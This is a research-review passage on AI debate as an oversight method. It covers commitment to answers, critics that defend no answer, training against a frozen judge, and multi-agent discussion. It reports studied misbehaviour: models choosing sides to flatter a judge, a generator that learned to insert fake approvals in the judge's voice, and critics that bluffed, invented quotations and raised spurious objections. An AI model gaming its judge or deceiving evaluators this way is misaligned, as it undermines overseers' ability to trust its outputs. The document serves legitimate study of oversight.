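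For training, the questions the debater gets wrong matter more. Suppose judges choose the correct answer in 40% of debates on those questions. A debater that argues for the false answer then wins 60% of the time, and training reinforces the mistake. If judges choose correctly 60% of the time, the debater would gain by switching to the correct answer. So the judge has to be right more than half the time on the questions the model would get wrong. Kenton and colleagues conclude that open debate is less likely than open consultancy to amplify a model's errors, which is good evidence for having an opponent. But on these questions, a judge could be right much more often in open debate than in open consultancy and still be right less than half the time.

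The researchers created the open debate condition only by relabelling the assigned debates, so overall judge accuracy should be the same in both. For open consultancy, they had to discard the sessions in which the consultant defended the answer the model would have rejected. Switching from assigned to open answers therefore improves the consultancy baseline without changing overall judge accuracy in debate.

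The discarded sessions also help show how assigned false answers differ from chosen ones. Judges were about equally accurate in open and assigned consultancy when the consultant argued for the true answer, but less accurate in open consultancy when it argued for a false one. Kenton and colleagues think this is because the questions a model gets wrong are harder than average, while assigned false answers are spread over easy and hard questions. If they are right, experiments with assigned answers make judges look better at catching errors than they would be in practice.

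None of this tests pre-commitment itself, because the debaters could not change sides in either condition. The protagonist also chose its answer in reply to a plain question, with no judge to persuade and nothing to win, so the choice was not strategic.

### Choosing an answer to suit the judge

A debater might choose a different answer if that improved its chance of winning. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, a 2025 study led by Maria Victoria Carro, tested this with four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The researchers used moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked each model every question five times, treated its most common answer as its belief, and then reworded the questions. They kept only the 145 of 300 questions on which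 every model's answer stayed the same after the rewording.

Before a debate, the researchers described the judge to a model and asked which side it wanted to defend. They wrote the description to clash with the model's belief. For instance, they told a model that put duty above retribution that the judge was vindictive and favoured vigilante justice. All four models often abandoned their earlier position and picked the side the judge would probably like. They rarely switched when they were given no description of the judge.

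We would expect this from Kovařík and Carey's model, in which the best answer to commit to is the one the judge will end up believing. Pre-commitment would hold a debater to that answer even if it were wrong. If the judge leans toward a wrong answer and both debaters are free to choose, both may start with that answer. Open debate has an advantage here because the opponent is automatically assigned the other answer, so someone still defends it.

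Facing an opponent didn't consistently discourage the models from switching sides. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where nobody would challenge them, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. Trained debaters might behave differently, since these models had no experience of winning or losing. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective and didn't play the character the models had read about. The switches therefore show what the models guessed would persuade a judge, and the study doesn't establish whether choosing a side this way helps a debater win.

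### Do models argue better for what they believe?

Assigning answers hides which answer a debater would have chosen. It also changes the debate if models argue worse for answers they don't believe. Kenton and colleagues ranked five debaters (four models, one of them in two settings) with Elo ratings, a method from chess that estimates strength from wins and losses. All five were more persuasive when they had the true answer. This could be because the truth is easier to defend, or because the model with the true answer usually believes it. These explanations are hard to separate on factual questions when a model knows most of the answers. The models had also been trained in ways that encourage honesty, which may have made them worse at defending answers they believed were false than a model trained only to win.

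Questions of opinion have no true answer that everyone accepts, so the 2025 study could look at belief alone. Each model argued for both sides in simultaneous debates, and all four had higher Elo ratings when defending what they believed. In consultancy, models also won more often with a position they believed, whether they had chosen it or been assigned it. The researchers take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

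A second test suggests the opposite. The researchers gave another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments by the same debater, one for the debater's belief and one against it, without telling it which was which. GPT-5-chat tended to prefer the argument against the debater's belief. It rated those arguments clearer and more relevant for all four debater models, and it generally found that they offered more evidence and attacked the opponent more.

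The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it often does in people, though they aren't sure the comparison carries over to AI. The judge's own opinions may be a simpler explanation. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side of a given question in about 85% of its verdicts, regardless of who was arguing or in what style. If it shares many opinions with the debaters, which is plausible for models trained on similar text, a debater defending its own belief will often be arguing for the side the judge already favors, and so could win more often with a worse argument.

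So the persuasive advantage of belief may come partly from the judge. Either way, in the 12% to 29% of Kenton and colleagues' debates where the model would have chosen the false answer, the side defending the truth may have started at a disadvantage. Assigning answers guarantees that someone argues for the truth, but they may not argue as well as they could.

### Assigned to different statements, but defending the same thing

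A debater with a fixed answer can still decide what that answer means. Carro and colleagues addressed this in a study published in October 2026. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated each pair over three rounds, each defending one statement in turns of at most 100 words. The researchers instructed both copies not to concede or abandon their statement.

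The researchers also added a rule they call an argumentation requirement. Each pair of statements belonged to a broader disagreement, and every argument had to fit the debater's side of it. One pair concerned American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The false one was that the country funded exploratory research and lost interest after deciding that such flights weren't viable. The debater with the false statement also had to argue from the broader claim that nobody had built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound.

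They imposed this rule because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position, using ambiguous wording while formally defending different statements. The supersonic example shows how easily this could happen. The American government did pay for work on a supersonic airliner, until Congress ended the funding in 1971. Without the rule, a debater could have defended much of the "false" statement with true facts, accepted that Concorde flew, and left the judge with little to decide. The rule instead forced it to make claims like "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist", which its opponent could answer by pointing to Concorde.

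This resembles the problem of the vague "household pet" answer, but here the vagueness would let an honest-leaning model avoid lying rather than help a liar avoid the evidence. The rule keeps the two sides' positions distinct, but it may also make the false side easier to beat, because the debater has to defend a sweeping falsehood when its assigned statement would have allowed a subtler one. The researchers ran no debates without the rule, so its effect on judges is unknown.

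### Human and model judges in the 2026 study

Judges said which statement they believed before and after the debate. The table shows the percentage who were right. The model judges in the table had no instructions about what to believe beforehand.

| Judge | Format | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 | Yes |
| Humans | Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 | No |
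| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8 | 90.4 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9 | 96.0 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 91.8 | 91.3 | No |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.4 | 84.8 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3 | 78.9 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Debate | 74.4 | 62.8 | No |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Debate | 68.2 | 58.6 | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3 | 47.5 | Yes |

The study had 507 human participants across five experiments, but the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from only 92 of them. Nineteen switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way. This is fairly strong evidence that the debates pushed people towards the truth, but weaker evidence that people end up as good judges. The final figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so it isn't clearly better than the 50% they would get by guessing.

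Most of the improvement came from people who began with the wrong general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, compared with a rise from 61.7% to 70.2% among people who began with the right one. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate.

The model judges started with much more knowledge, which left the stronger ones less room to improve. The three small open-source models at the bottom of the table had plenty of room to improve but got worse. Much of their trouble came from the order in which they read the arguments. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the case for the true statement came first, and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. No rule about the debaters' answers would fix a judge that favours whichever side it reads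 first, but presenting each debate in both orders reveals the bias.

Carro and colleagues also gave some model judges a general belief to start from, either true or false. This lowered the judges' average starting accuracy to around 50%, which left room for debate to improve it. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, but GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed. GPT-5.2's average hardly moved because debate made it more accurate when it started from the true belief (86.4% to 99.5%) and less accurate when it started from the false one (16.7% to 5.6%). The researchers had told the judges to respond from the belief they were given, but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Some judges may therefore have recognized which debater was right and still answered from the assigned belief.

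The researchers didn't measure how often Claude Opus 4.5 would have chosen the true statement, which is reasonable for a study of judges. They argue that other abilities matter too, since a debater assigned the false statement has to argue well for a claim that contradicts the information it has.

They also acknowledge that assigned statements test how judges do on average, not in the worst case. The researchers gave the liar in each debate one false statement, written to be plausible. A liar free to choose could look for the falsehood that this particular judge would find hardest to reject. The 2018 digit experiment allowed for this by giving the liar the best of nine possible lies for every picture. A text debate with two assigned answers has only one lie, and if that lie is weak, the judge's accuracy will look better than it would against a debater that chose its own.

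## Critics that defend no answer of their own

A multiple-choice question comes with false answers that a second debater can defend, but an open-ended task, such as writing a research plan, a proof or a computer program, usually has no obvious opposing answer. Recent training experiments therefore pair a generator with a critic that attacks its solution without proposing an alternative.

The generator works under something close to pre-commitment. In the experiment that Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026, the judge was instructed to consider only the original solution, even when the generator got a second turn to reply to the critic, so the generator gained nothing by correcting a mistake on that turn. The critic's side was also fixed, because its reward rose when the judge rejected the solution, but it never had to give the right answer.

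### Finding a flaw without solving the problem

A critic can sometimes show that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. In one of Kenton and colleagues' sample debates, the problem asks for the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. The generator assumed that part of the expression could take a value that it can't. The critic pointed this out in one paragraph, and the judge correctly rejected the answer without anyone having to find the true minimum. If the rules had required a rival answer, the critic would have had to solve a problem that the same model, acting as generator, had just failed.

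In a blog post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues explain that they keep only the generator's first response after training, so a rival answer from the critic would never reach a user. The critic's job is to challenge that first response as hard as possible. They compare it to a defence attorney, who argues a client's case whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the generator's solutions end up correct. They hope to use the method on tasks that no program can fully check, such as writing or open-ended research, and on attempts too long for people to read.

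The design makes it harder for the judge to decide whether the final answer is correct, because a solution with a gap in its reasoning can still end in the right answer. Once the critic has exposed a gap, the judge may have to work out the answer itself, which Kenton and colleagues consider much harder than confirming the gap. A correct rival answer could help by giving the judge two results to compare.

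### Why an objection can be cheap

The critic's reward is 1 − *r*, where *r* is the share of the judge's eight votes that go to the generator. Suppose the solution is correct and the judge would give it all eight votes. A critic that confirms the solution gets 0. A critic that invents a flaw and turns two votes against the solution gets 0.25. If the invented flaw changes no votes, the critic gets 0, the same as an honest critic.

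The critic also chooses its objection after reading the solution, so it needs only one that works against that particular solution, while the generator has to produce a solution that can withstand every objection. A free-form liar in the digit game had a similar advantage.

Requiring the critic to defend a rival answer would make some objections easier to refute. In another sample debate, the problem was to find the values of *x* that make three logarithms consecutive terms of a geometric sequence. The generator correctly answered 64 and 1/4. The critic complained that the generator had been inconsistent in ruling out *x* = 1 and hadn't proved that its two values were the only ones. The judge checked the algebra and dismissed the complaint. A rival answer based on this complaint would have included *x* = 1, which gives the terms 0, 1 and 2/3. These have no common ratio, so the generator could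 have refuted the rival answer in one line.

### Training against a frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both roles. Each role had its own instructions and its own private reasoning, which neither the judge nor the other player could see. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was not updated during training. On its own, it solved 66.7% of the held-out problems, which resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The model being trained started slightly below that score but soon passed it.

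The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress. They let the generator choose what to defend, whereas Arnesen and colleagues assigned sides.

They compared debate with two alternatives. In one, the judge scored the generator's solutions with no critic present. In the other, an answer checker rewarded correct final answers, which gave an approximate upper limit. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was:

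- 72.6% with the judge alone
- 74.7% with the judge and a critic
- 77.3% with the correct answers.

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers:

$$\frac{0.7474 - 0.7263}{0.7730 - 0.7263} = \frac{0.0211}{0.0467} \approx 0.45.$$

The 45% figure is uncertain because the upper limit comes from a single training run. If the true upper limit were 75.9%, the lower end of the researchers' 95% interval, the same gain would close about 66% of the gap. The two-point gain comes from four runs with a critic and three without. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they warn that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

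### How long the judge stayed reliable

Kenton and colleagues consider the higher peak less important than what happened after it. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, but with a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak. On a task without known answers, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked, so a method whose accuracy stays near its peak is much safer to use.

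To track the judge's reliability, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. It is 1 when every verdict is right and around 0 when the verdicts carry no information. Let *a* be the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of incorrect solutions that it accepts. If *p* is the share of all solutions that are correct and *q* is the share of all solutions that the judge accepts,

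$$\text{MCC} = (a - b)\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{q\,(1-q)}}.$$

This is more informative than the percentage of right verdicts. Suppose, for example, that 70 of 100 solutions are correct both before and after the generator learns to exploit the judge.

| | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions accepted | Generator's average reward | Right verdicts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 0.75 | 85% | 0.63 |
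| After | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 72% | 0.20 |

The judge still gives the right verdict 72% of the time, but it would be right 70% of the time if it accepted everything. In the real experiment, the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

Part of that delay may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters for debate to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. A generator that learns more slowly would take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. But the generators also behaved differently late in training, which suggests that the critic did more than slow training.

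Without a critic, the generator learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic, approving its own work. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. One problem was to count the orders in which a secretary might type the letters left after lunch. The generator assumed that the last letter would always be typed first, overlooking that it might arrive partway through the afternoon. It then wrote several imaginary approvals, and the judge accepted the wrong answer.

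With a critic, the generator gave up these tricks by late training, although it still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

The researchers also instructed the generator to give a convincing wrong answer. Its accuracy started much lower than that of a generator with normal instructions, but training raised it to a similar peak, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. This happened without a critic too, so it shows the effect of rewarding a freely chosen answer more than that of criticism. Kenton and colleagues call the instruction to give a wrong answer a mild test, since a written instruction is easier to unlearn than a habit acquired in training.

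### What the critics learned

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by late training it rarely did. Critics instructed to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions ended up behaving the same way as critics instructed to present the strongest case against the generator, because the reward favoured attack.

The critics developed two main strategies. One was to point out steps that the generator had skipped or claims it hadn't justified, which convinced the judge. The other was to quibble over the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. With the standard judge, quibbling sometimes won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority, so it earned only a small reward.

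The critic behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. It relied mostly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the generator's solution, claimed that the generator had misread the question, and put its accusations in bold or capital letters. The judge was easily swayed. The two critics were equally free to avoid naming an answer, so the quality of the judge must explain much of the difference in how badly they behaved.

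The critics may have been better at judging solutions than at convincing the judge. In a separate test, the researchers trained only the critic, using the correct answers. It learned to say whether a solution was right reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for getting the frozen judge to reach the right verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may change its initial verdict too rarely.

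### Word limits and rebuttals

Kenton and colleagues got these results only after limiting the critic's visible response to 50, 100 or 150 words, with larger penalties for longer overruns. In preliminary runs with no limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost every problem. The generator's accuracy then collapsed, they report in their blog post. When the critic always wins, correct and incorrect solutions get the same reward, so the generator learns nothing.

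All three word limits on the critic kept training stable, with similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, but the generator's accuracy did not fall. One drawback of the limit is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless something restrains them, and would like to find a restraint that doesn't also restrict useful criticism.

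Another restraint on the critic is to let the generator reply. The weakened judge stayed reliable for longer with a rebuttal turn than with criticism alone, and criticism alone worked better than no critic. The rebuttal raised the generator's accuracy almost to the level it reached with the standard judge and no rebuttal. Preliminary tests with the standard judge showed no advantage from adding a rebuttal, probably because that judge was already staying reliable.

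One sample shows how a short rebuttal can help. The generator had correctly solved a problem about two numbers satisfying *x*<sup>*y*</sup> = *y*<sup>*x*</sup>. The critic named no error but urged the judge to look closely at one of the derivatives. The generator replied that the derivative was standard and explained its purpose, and the weakened judge accepted the solution. The extra turn improved the verdicts but did not make the exchange more honest, since the generator also learned to write in capitals and accuse the critic of misconduct.

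Another team, whose work Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, had less success restraining its critic. Its generator also became more accurate during training, but its critic learned to sway the judge with spurious objections in harsh, emotional language, so the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. A generator can still learn from such a judge if the judge rejects incorrect solutions even more often. For example, if the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones, a correct solution has three times the expected reward of an incorrect one.

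Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team's model had nearly mastered its problems before training began, and that the team had limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). Their own experiment used harder problems and more capable models. The critic had no rival answer in either experiment, so that can't explain why the judge did so much worse in the other team's.

### Variants that worked no better

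Kenton and colleagues also tried allowing draws, which might have given the critic an alternative to attacking a solution it couldn't fault. In preliminary experiments, accuracy was no better than without a critic, and sometimes worse. The same was true when they used a ready-made critic that didn't learn alongside the generator. They conclude that the two have to train together.

Another variant had no critic. The judge saw two solutions to the same problem, both by the generator, and the one it preferred scored 1 while the other scored 0. The hope was that seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to fool with an incorrect one. Instead, the generator learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness.

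In this variant, neither solution responded to the other, and both could end in the same answer. Although it resembles a contest between rival answers, it therefore provides little evidence about how a critic would behave if it had to defend an alternative.

Having the generator write numbered steps, each with a length limit, also failed. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly. The researchers suspect that the formatting took effort away from the mathematics.

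### When an untrained critic helps

A critic can also help without any training. Elasky and colleagues tested critics that could agree or disagree with a solution but couldn't switch sides or write their own. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, and paired each debater model with a weaker judge. In the comparison condition, the model that wrote the solution argued for it with no critic.

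Each judge's score is its macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. This avoids rewarding a judge for accepting everything. The last column of the table shows how many points the critic added.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
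| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

Of the five results, only the three large gains are statistically significant. The first gain is sensitive to wording and falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

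In the three successful pairings, judges accepted incorrect solutions less often, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The critics rarely persuaded judges to reject a correct solution, even though they had no answer of their own to defend. They were free to agree, and no training had rewarded them for objecting. This fits the view that rewarding critics for objecting causes more bad criticism than the lack of a rival answer does, although the tasks and models also differed from those in the training experiments.

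Elasky and colleagues think a pairing succeeds only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also checked the solution much less often when a critic was present, and treated its disagreement as testimony to summarise.

The researchers stress that five pairings can't establish a general rule. Among the programming pairs, the critic also helped only the judge that was best at solving the problems alone. The researchers rewrote their summary for a wider audience, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, in June 2026 after adding a set of mathematics problems. It says that the judge must be above a certain level of capability for the critic to help.

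One independent critique gave the judge most of the benefit with fewer resources. Removing the later exchange of arguments made no measurable difference, which matches Kenton and colleagues' result for their standard judge but not for their weakened judge, which benefited from a rebuttal.

### Does a stronger attack make the answers better?

Training a generator and critic together is expensive, so in 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment tested a cheaper substitute, best-of-*N* selection, which draws several outputs from a model and keeps the highest-scoring one. This imitates some of the pressure of training without changing the model. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The researchers could strengthen the critic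 by keeping the critiques that lowered this probability most, or strengthen the generator by keeping the solutions that the judge still rated most likely to be correct after critique.

The main experiments covered 28 problems in programming, visual logic and formal mathematical proof. On the programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy when there was no critic. Adding a critic reversed this effect, but choosing the best of ten critiques instead of using an ordinary one did not detectably change the accuracy of the selected solutions. Rebuttals helped on programming and logic but hurt on formal proofs, where giving the generator more time to think worked better than debate.

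The result seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that the critic has to train with the generator, but the experiments may be measuring different things. Best-of-*N* selection picks the most persuasive solution to each problem separately, so it can't develop a trick that works on every problem, as the generator did when it learned to impersonate the judge. A critic that never adapts might cope with best-of-*N* selection but fail against a generator that learns such a trick. Arcadia Alignment also cautions that its estimates are too noisy to rule out a small benefit from stronger critics.

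One of its examples shows how a critique can persuade the judge without being accurate. The programming task is to compute the average number of random steps needed to visit every point on a branching path. In a very small case, the walker starts in the middle with one point on either side. The generator's formula gives 6, but the true average is 5, because the walker takes one step to the first point, one step back and an average of three more to reach the other.

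In a weak critique, the critic also calculated 6 and decided that the formula had matched by accident. This left the judge 59% confident in the solution. In a stronger critique, the critic claimed that the true value was 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment counts this as a successful counterexample, and the formula does fail on this case. But the critic's number was also wrong, and the judge didn't penalise the error.

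### The missing test with a rival answer

None of these experiments compares a critic that must commit to a rival answer with one that doesn't have to, so they can't show that a lack of commitment caused the bluffs, quibbles and invented quotations. The reward for rejection, the advantage of moving second and the weakness of the judge could each have caused them, and would also affect a critic with a rival answer. The image study did include such a comparison, but its players were search procedures that chose cells and could not bluff in words.

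Kenton and colleagues' setup would suit a direct test. One group of critics would train as before, while the other would have to name a different final answer before criticising the solution, and would win only if the judge found that answer more likely. This is practical in mathematics because it is easy to tell whether two final answers differ. The test would also need a rebuttal turn because, as with the critic that claimed 4 steps, a critic can give a specific false number without being penalised if nobody checks it.

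Requiring the critic to defend an answer of its own would probably help when the generator's solution is correct and hurt when it is incorrect. When the generator is right, the critic has to defend a false answer, which the generator can attack. When the generator is wrong, the critic may see the error without knowing the right answer. Suppose a critic can find the flaw in 60 of 100 wrong solutions but can find the right answer to only 20 of those 60 problems. In the other 40, it would have to attach a false answer to a valid objection, and the judge might then reject both.

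## Changing or conceding a position during a debate

A debater may discover during the debate that its answer is wrong. In the holiday example, Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. If Alice then switched and said, "Wait, no... Hawaii!", Irving and colleagues would give Bob the win, even if Hawaii is the best of the three.

### Why a debater who switches should lose

Irving and colleagues admit that this would be unnatural in a human discussion, where both sides learn as they go. Their reasoning applies to the end of training, when each debater should already be using its best arguments.

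Suppose Hawaii is the best destination. If Alice could open with "Alaska", switch to Hawaii and win, training would reward her even though she opened with a worse answer, and the traveller would get only that opening answer from the trained system. If switching makes her lose, she does better next time by opening with Hawaii.

The drawback appears while debaters still make mistakes. Suppose Alice opens with Alaska and then notices that the hotels there are closed for the season. In a zero-sum game, admitting this scores no higher than any other loss, so she does better on average by bluffing, even if the bluff has only a 10% chance of working. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained probably stopped conceding for a similar reason.

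Irving and colleagues compare a losing debater to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight, which worsens the expected score but raises the chance of winning. They suggest the judge could give a score between −1 and 1 instead of naming a winner. Suppose a calm defence wins 5% of the time and otherwise loses narrowly, while a wild accusation wins 15% of the time and otherwise loses badly. If only winning counts, the losing debater makes the accusation. If the judge instead scores a win at 0.2, a narrow loss at −0.2 and a bad loss at −0.9, the calm defence averages −0.18 and the accusation about −0.7.

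A judge could also give a smaller penalty to a debater who admits a mistake. But the smaller the penalty, the less a debater loses by opening with the wrong answer.

The 2018 paper also proposes using a new pair of debaters at every step and having the judge decide which of the two did better. The Alice at step seven then has no reason to defend a mistake by the Alice at step two. But the judge has to rate statements from the middle of a debate, which may be much harder than judging the debate as a whole.

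### Committing to "this can't be settled"

A debater who doesn't know the answer could also say so at the start. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward this, but only if the debater successfully argues that nobody could settle the question within the debate. Without that reward, questions that are too hard would produce confident wrong answers that look just like right ones.

In the holiday debate, Alice could claim that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob would then have to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska could offset. He might show that only Bali fits the traveller's budget.

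The paper's more formal example is a debate, limited to 100 statements, about who would win a game from a given position. Alice says the game will last too long for the debate to settle it. The two then play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. Bob refutes her answer if he wins within 100 moves; otherwise, she has justified it.

Alice has to show that Bob can't avoid a long game without giving up his win. Pointing out that very long games exist isn't enough. Other researchers have constructed Go games of more than 10<sup>47</sup> moves, but professional games rarely last more than 400.

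Debaters need to commit in advance to the answer "this can't be settled", as they do to any other. If a debater could switch to it halfway through, it could open with a bold guess and withdraw it when challenged. The judge's standard for accepting this answer also matters, because debate becomes useless if a debater can win every time by pleading ignorance. Irving and colleagues point out that experimenters would notice if this happened too often. They might not notice the opposite failure, where one debater should have admitted ignorance but its opponent couldn't show it.

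### Discussions in which models revise their answers

In a separate line of research, AI models can change their answers freely. Researchers usually call this multi-agent debate, but "discussion" describes it better. Several models answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. The aim is a better joint answer, usually without opposed rewards or a weaker judge. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) also distinguishes debate for oversight from debate for generating answers.

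*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early and influential version of debate in which models can change their answers. In one of its problems, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of the model counted 225 gems, and another correctly counted 595. After they read each other's solutions, the first copy changed its answer to 560 and, a round later, to 595. Under the rule against switching, it would have lost when it changed its answer to 560.

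Three copies of a ChatGPT model debating for two rounds answered 81.8% of arithmetic problems correctly, compared with 67.0% for one copy and 69.0% for a majority vote among three. On school mathematics problems, the figures were 85.0%, 77.0% and 81.0%, and debate's advantage over voting was about as large as the margin of error. Du and colleagues also found problems on which every copy started with a wrong answer but the group still reached the right one, which a vote on the first answers cannot do.

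They noticed, though, that the models were rather "agreeable", perhaps because of how developers had trained them. Prompts that made the models more stubborn led to longer discussions and better final answers. These prompts differed only slightly from the others. The more stubborn models were told to use the others' opinions "as additional advice", while the rest were told to base their updated answer on those opinions.

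### Right answers lost and wrong answers corrected

Later studies found that discussion can also make answers worse. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten different groups of three from GPT-4o-mini and two weaker models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared each group's majority vote before and after two rounds of discussion on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, and ran the test five times.

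On common-sense questions, all ten groups did worse after discussion, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points. On a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, seven groups did worse, and one fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. On school mathematics, six of the ten improved. Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

Across all rounds, agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent with a right answer was most likely to abandon it when nobody else in the group agreed. Wynn and colleagues told the agents they would earn a payoff for each correct answer, but this didn't reduce the harmful changes and in many cases increased them.

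A model may also change its answer just because someone asks again. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these changes from those caused by other agents. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy reconsidered its answer in three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

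The copies changed 37% of their answers when working alone. The table shows the direction of these changes and of the changes that happened only when a copy could see the others' work.

| When the copy changed its answer | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When reconsidering alone | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Not alone, but after seeing the others' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
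| Only after also reading their reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 |

When copies reconsidered alone, 1,466 right answers and 1,811 wrong answers stayed the same. Seeing the other copies' answers turned 20% of those right answers wrong and 19% of those wrong answers right.

However, in about half of the cases where a copy started with a wrong answer, none of the other four copies had the right one, so there were fewer opportunities for correction. Hao and colleagues therefore looked only at wrong answers that another copy could have corrected, and adjusted for how many copies shared the starting answer. Corrections were then about nine percentage points more common than harmful changes.

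Even so, the exchange did not make the group more accurate. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time, whether the copies reconsidered alone or read each other's reasoning. The exchange corrected 107 group answers, made another 107 wrong, and used 57% more text.

These rates may not hold for other models. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when reconsidering alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

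### Whether discussion adds anything to voting

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers a mathematical reason why discussion might not help on average. In its model, an agent's belief works like a tally of the answers it has seen, and each round adds neighbouring agents' latest answers.

Suppose an agent's tally has six right answers and four wrong ones, so it believes the right answer with 60% probability. It then sees five new answers, each also 60% likely to be right. On average, three of them are, and its expected belief is

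$$\frac{6+3}{10+5} = 60\%.$$

In a particular discussion, its belief could rise to 73% if all five are right or fall to 40% if all five are wrong, but on average it stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

A vote among independent agents does better than this because their mistakes partly cancel out. Discussion can destroy that benefit by making the agents repeat each other's mistakes. Choi and colleagues found that a single copy of Qwen2.5-7B solved 81% of their arithmetic problems, while a vote among five copies was right on 99%. After two rounds of discussion in which every copy saw every answer, the vote's accuracy fell to 76%, and after five rounds it fell to 67%. Across seven benchmarks, voting averaged 76.9% without discussion, 73.8% after two rounds and 70.5% after five. The martingale model doesn't explain why the arithmetic score fell below that of a single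 copy.

The model also assumes that agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them. A proof that an agent can check should influence it more than an extra vote would. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents this model alongside a rival theory, in which discussion can help if at least one of the initial responses is strongly consistent with the truth.

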